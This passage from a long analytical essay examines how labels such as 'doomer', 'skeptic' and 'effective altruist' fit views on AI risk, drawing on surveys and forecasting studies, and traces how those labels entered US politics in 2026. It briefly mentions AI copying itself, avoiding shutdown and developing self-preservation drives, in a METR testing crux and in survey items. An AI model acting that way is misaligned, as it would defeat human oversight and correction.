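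That is possible, but the survey doesn't establish it. People who already fear AI have more reason to read the literature in which these terms appear, so their concern could be the cause of their familiarity. The link is also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages at random. One was by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and another was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. A few pages can't teach someone the subject, but the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics only need to be informed. A skeptic could also attribute the safety researchers' fears to a lack of knowledge, since they knew less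 than the others about some ordinary machine learning, such as Markov random fields.

The sample limits all of these findings. People interested in AI risk may have been more likely to answer an email about it, only 87 respondents got past the reading passage, and the safety researchers came mostly from one fellowship. The answers also predate most of the progress of 2025 and 2026. At the time, only 27% of the respondents thought existing methods could produce AGI, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

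### Eight weeks of argument

A survey records what people think before anyone has challenged them. If the two camps disagree only because they misunderstand each other, a long and careful argument might bring them together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports one such attempt, made in spring 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find out what they disagree about and what evidence would change their minds.

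The organisers, who included Tetlock, recruited 11 people "concerned" about AI and 11 "skeptics". The concerned participants were all specialists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in effective altruism had recommended them. Nine of the skeptics were "superforecasters", generalists with an excellent record of predicting events, and two were specialists. For eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and debated online and by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

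Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The groups converged only slightly, and little of that was due to persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

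The participants also searched for "cruxes", questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

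This figure is less discouraging than it seems, because no single piece of evidence is likely to do much better. Suppose a concerned forecaster at 20% and a skeptic at 1% agree that a test has an even chance of an alarming result. An alarming result would move them to 30% and 2%, and a reassuring one to 10% and 0%. The gap between them would go from 19 points to either 28 or 10, which still average 19. Two people can expect a result to bring them closer on average only if they disagree about how likely each result is. The organisers remark that the participants would already disagree less if one question could settle most of the matter.

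The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would become. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics expected this by 2450. When the organisers asked about a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including the death of half the population and a severe loss of wellbeing, the median estimates were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics.

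The label "skeptic" accurately described the group's views on extinction this century but misrepresented their views on AI in general. One skeptic protested, "I consider that I'm risk concerned", and another called a 1% risk high.

The Forecasting Research Institute traces much of the remaining gap to beliefs that are not specific to AI. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, although they said a real demonstration of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. The concerned participants started from the extinctions that often followed when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on a continent. They were more willing to trust a chain of reasoning about something that had not yet happened.

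The organisers chose participants who strongly disagreed, so these findings apply to people at the two ends of the range and cannot show how many are in between. Most of the skeptics were generalists and all of the concerned were specialists, so the comparison mixes opinion with profession.

The collaboration grew out of a larger 2022 tournament, in which AI specialists had also put the risk of extinction much higher than superforecasters did. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI's progress, and the superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%. But individual participants' accuracy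 on the short-term questions had no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw, so the specialists' smaller error is not clearly a point in favour of the worried side. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* likewise reports that, in another survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

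Experts and superforecasters have since drawn closer on how important AI will be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, and a 24% chance that it would matter as much as agriculture. Superforecasters gave 34% and 23%, having raised their estimates about twice as much as the experts over the previous nine months. This was a different panel, though, and the question concerned AI's importance rather than its danger. Majorities of both groups expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. Most of the collaboration's own questions will not have answers until 2030.

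### Where the arguments part

People's estimates do not show which step of the reasoning they disagree about. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for those steps in *Why They Disagree*, a study of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series that has featured many people from the AI industry and its critics. They posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

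Language models broke each guest's remarks about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. A premise could be a definition, a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement. The models supplied any premise that an argument needed but the speaker had left out. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains and had no reservations about 196. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions on the same topic and marked the premises that contradicted each other. They separated "root" disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were resolved.

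LeCun's disagreement with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, is an example. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and countermeasures to spread as they have with earlier technologies. For example, a personal AI assistant would block manipulative messages from other AIs, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, with no second chance after a fatal error. Both think extinction would be bad, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from a failure, and whether the history of countermeasures applies to disasters that nobody survives.

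That pattern held across the debate over existential risk. Claims about cause and effect made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the roots. Current facts were the most common kind of premise, at 39%, but made up only 19% of the roots, and value judgements made up 11%. This fits the adversarial collaboration, where people who agreed about much of the near future still disagreed about what would follow from it.

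The study also bears on whether two labels are enough. An earlier version of *Why They Disagree* contrasted a "doomer" perspective with a "boomer" one. In the revision, Koçak and colleagues classify each conclusion, rather than each speaker, as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. Some guests had drawn both an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion about existential risk, so they had to discard 40 pairs that would have compared a speaker with themselves.

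"Optimist" and "pessimist" describe opposing sides well in the debate over existential risk, but much less well in the debate over human relationships. An optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion about existential risk contradicted each other in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on relationships. On jobs, for instance, Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they differ over whether the losses will correct themselves and whether they call for urgent action. Disagreements about relationships seemed to be more about what counts as a real human connection, although there were too few examples to be sure.

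The corpus is limited because one host chose the guests, and they were speaking in public. The models may also have missed conflicts over values, which speakers often leave unstated. Koçak and colleagues reply that the models recovered many unstated values (43% of all the value premises), and that the adversarial collaboration reached the same result by having opponents question each other for weeks. The reply is somewhat persuasive, but reconstructing what a speaker took for granted still requires interpretation.

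### The case against "ethics versus alignment"

These studies mostly compare people who fear catastrophe with people who don't. The other familiar division is between researchers who study present harms and those who fear loss of control. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, call it a "false binary". They capitalize "Ethics" and "Alignment" to mark them as stereotypes. In the stereotype, people in the Ethics camp care about bias and inequality, regard the problem as social and dismiss the excitement about AI, while people in the Alignment camp care about extinction, regard the problem as technical and think the excitement is justified.

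They argue in part that the names mislead. "Short-term" poorly describes discrimination, which will be around for the foreseeable future, and "long-term" poorly describes control problems that could cause serious harm within a decade. Effective altruism, supposedly on the other side from ethics, is itself a view in moral philosophy. Biased police software is a safety problem for the people it misidentifies.

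They also point to beliefs the two groups share. Both think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both want strong regulation and support many of the same proposals. Both worry that design flaws built into AI now will be hard to remove later.

Other disputed questions cut across the division, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether intelligence can be quantified, whether the power of AI companies is antidemocratic, and whether openly released models will pose a serious danger. Someone's answers may correlate with their camp, but many people hold combinations that fit neither. Both the political left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who do not. Bristow and colleagues make the same point about e/acc and its cautious opponents in a shorter version for a 2024 conference.

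These arguments refute the idea that everyone fits one of two uniform camps. They don't show that the labels are uninformative, which would require measuring how often the beliefs go together. Bristow and colleagues argue from examples and published commentary, and withhold some of their references because the subject is sensitive. In the earlier calculation with a correlation of 0.64, 41% of people matched neither stereotype, but the label was still right nine times out of ten on any one question.

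In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) counted papers to find out whether research on AI safety is mainly about existential risk, as much public discussion assumes. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for work on AI or machine learning whose title, abstract or keywords included words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 influential ones, for a total of 2,783, and kept 383 after screening.

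They sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that fails on blurred pictures or because its training data contains mistakes. Others dealt with deliberate attacks, with systems whose workings nobody can inspect, and with robots or software agents that do something dangerous while learning by trial and error. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, included a few papers about superintelligence and extinction. Kasirzadeh (2025) adds in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that about two-thirds of the 383 papers propose or test practical remedies.

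The review makes it hard to maintain that everyone who works on AI safety is preoccupied with extinction, but its method favours a broad picture of the field. A search for "robust" finds a lot of ordinary machine learning research, and the review left out online forums such as LessWrong and most preprints, where people worried about extinction do much of their writing. It acknowledges both omissions. A paper's topic is also weak evidence of what its author fears. Amodei and Christiano co-wrote two of the 11 papers that the review's additional search started from, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *AI Safety via Debate*. Both men take the risk of catastrophe seriously, yet *Concrete Problems* discusses a clumsy cleaning robot. The review shows that the label "AI safety" is a poor guide to what someone works on, but it doesn't measure what safety researchers believe.

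### The differences that remain

Critics of the binary accept that the two groups differ. Bristow and colleagues identify disagreement over the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as arguably one of the root differences. People in Alignment generally think that continued progress will eventually produce agents nobody can control, while people in Ethics generally think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Goodwill would not remove this disagreement, which leads to many others, including over how urgent the problem is, how much money it deserves and whether people who warn about it seem sincere.

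Values may divide the two groups even where their forecasts agree. Bristow and colleagues describe Alignment's priorities as mainly utilitarian, concerned with the greatest number of people, including future generations. Ethics gives priority to those worst off now. Suppose a researcher from each group accepted a 1% chance of extinction this century. One could still put most of a budget into reducing that chance, because so many lives depend on it, while the other put most of it into stopping a harm that poor people already suffer. This is in some tension with the podcast study, where values caused few of the disagreements about existential risk. But that study compared people who thought extinction likely with people who thought it unlikely, and neither group was asked to choose between preventing extinction and preventing something else.

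Methods differ too. Field borrows a distinction from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. People who take an "engineering" approach start from the failures of existing systems and ask which will get worse, while those who take a "philosophy" approach start from very advanced systems and use thought experiments to ask what such systems would do. In the adversarial collaboration, the skeptics' distrust of long theoretical arguments looks like the same division. More evidence can't easily resolve it, because the two sides disagree about what counts as evidence.

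Funding gives people a practical reason to care which group they belong to. Researchers in AI ethics complain that work on existential risk draws money, students and government attention away from work on harms that have already occurred. Some people who work on existential risk deny this imbalance. Either way, the labels partly reflect which institutions support a person's work, and that support can continue after the person's opinions change.

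### What a label predicts

Field's survey allows a rough test of one self-chosen label, because it separates people who described themselves as AI safety researchers from academics and people in industry. The table gives each group's average agreement with eight of the statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | AI safety | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
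| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
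| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The label best predicts whether someone thinks catastrophic risks are overstated and whether they think people could always turn AI off. It is somewhat worse at predicting how close they think AGI is, and it predicts almost nothing about their responses to the last two statements. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, and people in industry most firmly rejected the idea that safety work wastes time. These averages come from very few people. The safety researchers' figures are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably only seven of them.

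The closest evidence on "accelerationist" is Field's question about when to build AGI. Respondents who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on whether we can always turn AI off, and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. How soon someone wants AGI is a fair guide to how controllable they think AI is. But none of these studies specifically recruited members of e/acc, so they provide little evidence of what its supporters believe beyond their enthusiasm for speed.

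A label is a poor guide to a person's views on jobs, companionship or the distant future. Forecasting Research Institute participants whose estimates of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 differed more than a hundredfold gave fairly similar estimates over a thousand years. These studies also don't show whether someone who fears extinction cares less about biased software, because none reports the same people's views on both.

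A label can correctly predict someone's forecast without predicting the policy they want. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration saw no reason for governments to treat a 1% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity differently from a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high".

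## How a label spreads from specialists to national politics

A label can spread widely even if it predicts only some of a person's views. How far it spreads depends largely on whether people with big audiences find it useful. For most of its history, "effective altruist" meant little outside universities and Silicon Valley, but in September 2026 the US government used the label.

### Five stages

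An insiders' term typically passes through five stages before the general public uses it. The stages overlap, and a label can stall at any of them or drop back to an earlier one.

1. Use in a small network. People who discuss a subject every day need short names for things, and using the right word also shows that someone belongs. Much of the vocabulary of AI risk comes from LessWrong, which Justen describes as the place to take AGI seriously in the 2010s, before the mainstream did. Some of its readers went on to run the industry. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reportedly organised a LessWrong reading group at an earlier job. A term fails at this stage if it only works as an in-joke, like "AI notkilleveryoneism".

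2. Attachment to a recognisable group. Outsiders remember a word more easily if they can picture the people it refers to. Effective altruists are easy to picture because they have founders, a pledge, an online forum and even a membership survey. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites the 2024 survey, in which 70% of members leaned left, 75% were white, 69% were male and the average age was 32. A label can fail here by covering too many groups at once, which is a difficulty for TESCREAL and its seven ideologies.

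3. Adoption by prominent figures. Investors, officials and broadcasters have little reason to learn a specialist's word unless it does something for them, such as discrediting a proposal they oppose. If nobody powerful has that need, the word stays where it is.

4. Explanation in the press. When an official uses an unfamiliar word, reporters have to tell readers what it means. Even a skeptical article teaches people the word. The label fails if editors think the quarrel matters only to the people in it.

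5. Everyday shorthand. Eventually people use the word without explaining it, partly because it is short. "Doomer" fits into a headline and "person who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe" does not. A label falls short of this stage if readers forget it between one news story and the next, so that reporters have to explain it again each time.

### "Decel" and "doomer" in 2023

The investors who took up e/acc in 2023 brought its insults, "doomer" and "decel", to a larger audience. That November, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and reinstated him within days. Two of the directors who voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism, and e/acc supporters online blamed "decels" for the firing.

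"Decel" didn't get much further. Fortune (2026), in an article about later resignations, recalls that much of the public saw the dismissal as an internal corporate story. The word also means nothing to someone who has never heard of accelerationism. "Doomer" is easier to understand, and that year there were well-known people to apply it to, because Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction both made the news in May. In December, Politico's *How effective altruism, described by some as a cult* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that people increasingly called the movement a cult, even as its billionaire supporters poured money into Washington. Some readers must have learned of the movement and the insult at the same time.

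### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks did more than anyone else to bring these labels into government. He is a technology investor and co-host of *All-In*, a popular podcast about business and politics, and he was President Trump's AI "czar" for the first year of Trump's second term.

By November 2025 Sacks was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. Fortune (2025) reported the claim that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money". According to a summary on Briefly, Sacks also relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour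 strict AI regulation or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

The map is good evidence that a few donors support many organisations. The poll does little to show that those organisations changed anyone's mind, because China and the United States differ in press freedom, recent economic growth and much else that could affect opinions of AI. A better test would compare Americans' views before and after the spending, or compare people who had seen the groups' messages with people who had not.

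The phrase adapts "military-industrial complex", President Eisenhower's 1961 name for the alliance between the armed forces and weapons makers. An earlier adaptation, "censorship-industrial complex", portrays efforts to make the internet safer as a plot against free speech. After a nine-month investigation, Type Investigations (2026) and MIT Technology Review found that this idea had begun as a niche theory on the far right and went on to shape many actions of the second Trump administration. Such phrases present scattered organisations as a single actor with a single motive. That picture is hard to disprove, because each new group that issues a warning looks like another part of the complex.

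The label did not yet control policy in May 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough for officials to consider reviewing the most advanced models before release. Basu (2026) reports in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that Trump weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was far too long. While the plan was under consideration, the technology newsletter Platformer ran an article titled *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. "Doomer" was by then familiar enough to use in a headline without explanation, and the administration it described would soon campaign against doomers.

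### September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Researchers had left AI companies with public warnings before, but none had attracted nearly as much attention. Fortune attributes the difference to the public's mood. Hardly anyone objected to data centres when Hinton left Google in 2023 or when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Three independent opinion trackers first recorded a majority of Americans opposing data centres in February and March 2026. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that the public was less receptive to the earlier warnings, and that this changed during 2026 because events such as OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem persuaded people outside the industry that AI might affect them.

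Within days Amodei had published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, like Altman and Musk, had spoken in favour of slowing down. Over 1,000 employees of AI laboratories had endorsed the idea in July. These endorsements made it harder to dismiss a slowdown as the wish of a few outsiders and gave its opponents a pressing reason to discredit it.

On 11 September the hosts of *All-In* spent much of an episode portraying the alarm over Coxon's post as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. On 14 September, as chipmakers' shares fell after Amodei's essay, Trump called Jensen Huang, who was on stage at the podcast's summit. Trump told him that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax." Trump also posted that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", and compared fear of AI with other supposed hoaxes,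 including global warming and the investigation of his ties to Russia.

Trump's posts had alleged a conspiracy without saying who was behind it. By the next day, an account belonging to the Pentagon's technology office had pointed to effective altruists by posting a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs that office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the White House reposted the Pentagon's slogan.

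The Pentagon had quarreled with the movement earlier in the year. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had mocked "defective altruism", according to *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026). Officials therefore already had a label for their opponents by September.

Journalists started explaining the name almost at once. In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, published by Axios on 15 September, Scribner (2026) described the movement's origins in charity, its association with the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried and its support for AI safety. Two days later, the news site Semafor published *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), which reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The article's summary described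 them as people who "focus on reducing harm from the tech" and weigh progress heavily against risk. The label's meaning had thus widened within three days of the slogan's appearance, since this description would cover most people who want AI regulated, including many who have never given money to a charity that effective altruists recommend.

Trump returned to the subject on Saturday 19 September, promising that the government would not "hinder or stifle" the industry. The following week, a memo about effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and described it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The memo's author, a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House, claimed that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The author named Amodei among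 the people who built the movement's network. The author also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", but did not directly attribute any of these causes to Amodei.

The adviser wanted the label as well as the argument because the label can link Amodei to unrelated causes. Some effective altruists do work on shrimp welfare, which has no bearing on whether people can control advanced AI, but a reader who accepts that Amodei is an effective altruist may still come to associate him and his warnings with shrimp. Amodei denies belonging to the movement. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", although her husband once led a philanthropy that funded AI safety.

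"Effective altruism" had reached the press twice before, after the collapse of Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 and in Politico's 2023 coverage. Most of the public evidently forgot the term each time, and in 2026 reporters again had to begin by defining it. The label had therefore passed the fourth stage three times without entering everyday use. The campaign's effect on public opinion is unclear. Forlini points out that fear of AI appeared to grow during the campaign, and asks whether the attacks would neutralise the movement or give it its largest platform yet.

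### Johnston's analysis

Johnston tried to find out who was behind the backlash by collecting posts on X (formerly Twitter). Using keyword searches and AI tools, Johnston gathered over 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts that were promoting the case against AI safety. Johnston then sorted the accounts' posts into nine "lines of attack". Four of them were:

- calling effective altruism a "doomer cult";
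- connecting AI safety with the "woke left";
- criticising the testing group METR;
- arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

All of these arguments were circulating before September. Johnston found that each line of attack spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation, and suggests that Amodei's essay drew attention to METR.

Many of the most active accounts had links to the AI industry or the government. They included the White House, *All-In*, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and three political groups that oppose strict regulation: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. Andreessen Horowitz funds some of this advocacy. But Johnston also found that some people with no known industry ties posted heavily, such as Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". So did a few people on the left who dismiss fears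 about safety as industry hype, such as Jim Stewartson.

Johnston searched for people who were attacking AI safety, so the counts cannot show how common such attacks were among all posts about AI. People were posting more about AI in general in those weeks, and an increase in attacks means less if warnings increased just as fast. A keyword search also misses posts that make the same argument in different words.

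Selecting accounts by their activity in a given week can produce a spike by itself. Suppose 1,000 accounts each attack AI safety in one week out of ten, at random, so about 100 do so in any given week. If a researcher picks the 100 that are active this week and graphs their earlier posts, only about 10 will have been active in any previous week. The graph will show a tenfold spike even though the total number of active accounts hasn't changed. Selection is unlikely to explain all of Johnston's spike, since it followed a known event and officials joined in publicly. But choosing accounts for their part in the September backlash could have exaggerated it.

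AI tools can introduce errors of their own. If 1% of posts are real attacks, and a tool catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest, then more than two-thirds of the posts it flags will not be attacks. A good keyword search reduces the problem by removing most irrelevant posts first. Sarcasm is especially difficult to classify, because effective altruists themselves joke about belonging to a doomer cult.

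The categories also involve judgement. "Lines of attack" includes both calling someone a cultist, which is a personal attack, and the argument about liability law, which is a policy position a critic could hold without hostility to opponents. Counting them together makes the backlash seem more personal than some of it was.

Johnston is also a participant in the dispute. Johnston founded The Midas Project, which introduced itself in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum as "a new AI safety organization" and asked readers to help it press an AI company to publish a safety policy. The group also runs Model Republic, which published the analysis. Johnston therefore has a motive to find that the other side's anger is artificial. The posts are still real, and Johnston reports exceptions that weaken the case, including the critics with no industry ties.

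### Shared interest and coordination

Johnston asks whether the backlash was honest skepticism or a coordinated campaign. A third possibility is that people with the same interests reacted to the same news. Someone who had invested in AI companies did not need instructions to dislike Coxon's post or the fall in chip stocks. We would expect simultaneous posts with similar arguments from either coordination or shared interest. Evidence of coordination would have to be something shared interest cannot easily produce, such as payments, circulated drafts or identical wording with no public source.

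Obsolete describes an influencer campaign for Build American AI, the sister organisation of Leading the Future. Marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that over 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the industry, some of which attacked "AI doomers". One of the posts disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI.

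These reports make it more plausible that someone paid for part of the September backlash, but they do not establish it. The campaigns that Model Republic describes ran for more than a year and covered several subjects, and Model Republic infers most of the payments. The clearest coordination was inside the government, where officials repeated one another's message and the White House reposted the Pentagon's slogan. Governments normally coordinate what they say, and this message was public from the start.

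The people applying the labels make the same inference in the other direction. On 17 September, Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic backed organisations that warn about AI's harms. On 29 October, Wang (2026) alleged in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article in a conservative student newspaper at Stanford, that there was a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a mandatory slowdown through a network of political committees, philanthropies, research organisations and advocacy groups. Johnston writes that the charge of a concerted campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

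People who worry about extinction plan their messages. The Philadelphia Inquirer described a gathering in the Bay Area in spring 2026, where a panel of experts in talking to the public about AI catastrophe discussed how to spread the warning. The panel included Jeffrey Ladish, who had left Anthropic in 2022. But planning does not explain why the public reacted so strongly to Coxon. Much of the same network, with the same donors, existed during the resignations of 2024 and February 2026, and those warnings spread much less widely. Lambert thinks Coxon was "totally unaware" of what would follow.

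### Sankar's argument

Shyam Sankar made a fuller case for naming effective altruists as a political force. He is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, which The Free Press published on 14 September, Sankar (2026) argues roughly as follows.

1. Effective altruism is "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". Its ideas and money run through the institutions that build AI and those that seek to govern it.
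2. Its moral theory ranks everyone's needs on a single scale. It therefore gives no special weight to Americans, to human beings or to people alive today.
3. Its followers want to restrict the public's access to the most important technology of the century. They resemble Lenin's "vanguard", a small group that claims a special insight into the future and a right to make others comply.
4. Americans therefore deserve to know about the movement's influence.

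The claim about money is largely right. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Time magazine found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Influence of this sort is a proper subject for reporters, and a label can help the public follow it. Someone who reads about five separate research groups might want to know that one donor supports them all. (Whether this should make the groups less believable is a separate question.)

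Disclosure matters most when an organisation presents itself as something else. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* recounts that Humans First, which campaigns against the AI industry in the language of the populist right, grew out of a Center for AI Safety project with early funding from Open Philanthropy. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls it a fake grassroots movement that recruited Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, two prominent conservative broadcasters, to sign its founding document. A conservative considering joining would reasonably want to know where the group came from. But its origin does not show that its supporters are insincere. According to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, populists such as Bannon were already at odds with Musk, Andreessen and other technology leaders within Trump's coalition over AI and several other issues.

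Published figures can overstate the movement's spending on AI. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article and criticises it as deceptive. The article cited a report from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, as evidence that "doomers" were spending a fortune. The report counted $5.9 billion from a network of donors around Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so the total almost certainly includes a lot of money that had nothing to do with AI. The sum for candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations was $611 million, which is still a lot of money but only about a tenth of the total.

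Sankar's other steps are weaker. "Unseen" is an exaggeration for a movement that debates its ideas on a public forum and whose main funder publishes descriptions of its AI programme. The second step describes a real strand of effective altruist philosophy, but a person can oppose a dangerous technology without accepting any of it. Hinton's warnings, for example, do not depend on the moral status of shrimp. The third step treats a policy as evidence of a wish to rule. Some effective altruists do want to limit who can obtain the most powerful models, and their reasons might be mistaken, but such limits are not in themselves Leninist, since governments also restrict access to explosives and pathogens.

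The fourth step still holds despite these objections because it depends only on the first. If voters ought to know who pays for warnings about AI, they also ought to know who pays for reassurance, so the step applies to Sankar, whose company profits from selling AI to the government, and to the investors behind Leading the Future.

### Critics on the left

Progressive writers also attacked effective altruism in the same weeks, but they rejected Trump's reasons for doing so. Writing in The Nation on 23 September, Futrelle called the administration's version a conspiracy theory and ridiculed the idea that Silicon Valley has "far-left" billionaires. Futrelle thought Trump was protecting the stock market, which relied on AI spending. But Futrelle also called the movement's real excesses "far worse" than doomerism and presented Bankman-Fried as its poster boy.

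*The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, The New Republic, 12 October 2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it gave them a justification for hoarding money and for the oligarchy they wanted to build. The argument has some force, since the philosophy encourages people to earn a fortune in order to give it away, and a billionaire can cite future donations as a reason to keep making money. It is less convincing about members who pledge a tenth of an ordinary salary to charity.

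The right accused effective altruists of obstructing American technology companies on behalf of globalists, and the left accused them of serving the people who own those companies. The accusations can overlap, because the same donor can be a technology billionaire, a supporter of Democrats and an advocate of regulation. But they lead to different policies. Sankar wants fewer restrictions on AI, while a critic of oligarchy might want more, along with higher taxes on the people who fund both sides.

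Some criticism from Democrats was closer to the industry's own. One Democratic donor, a technology entrepreneur who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", and that what they said about AI safety was "bullshit".

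## How a label changes whether a speaker is believed

People on every side of the dispute seem to assume that a damaging label makes a speaker less persuasive, and the memo that linked Dario Amodei to shrimp welfare relied on that assumption. A label could have this effect in three ways. Listeners may trust the speaker less. They may find the speaker convincing but avoid agreeing in public because they don't want to be seen as part of the same group. Or the speaker may expect one of these reactions and say nothing.

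No published experiment appears to have tested whether people believe a speaker less when that speaker is called a "doomer", an "effective altruist" or an "accelerationist". The nearest evidence comes from experiments on conspiracy theories, environmental activism and party politics, and some of it contradicts the assumption that labels make speakers less credible.

### Labels for claims

The phrase "conspiracy theory" is a useful test case because scholars have long argued that it discredits an allegation regardless of the evidence. In *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, Wood (2016) pointed out that nobody had tested this claim, and ran two online experiments with Americans.

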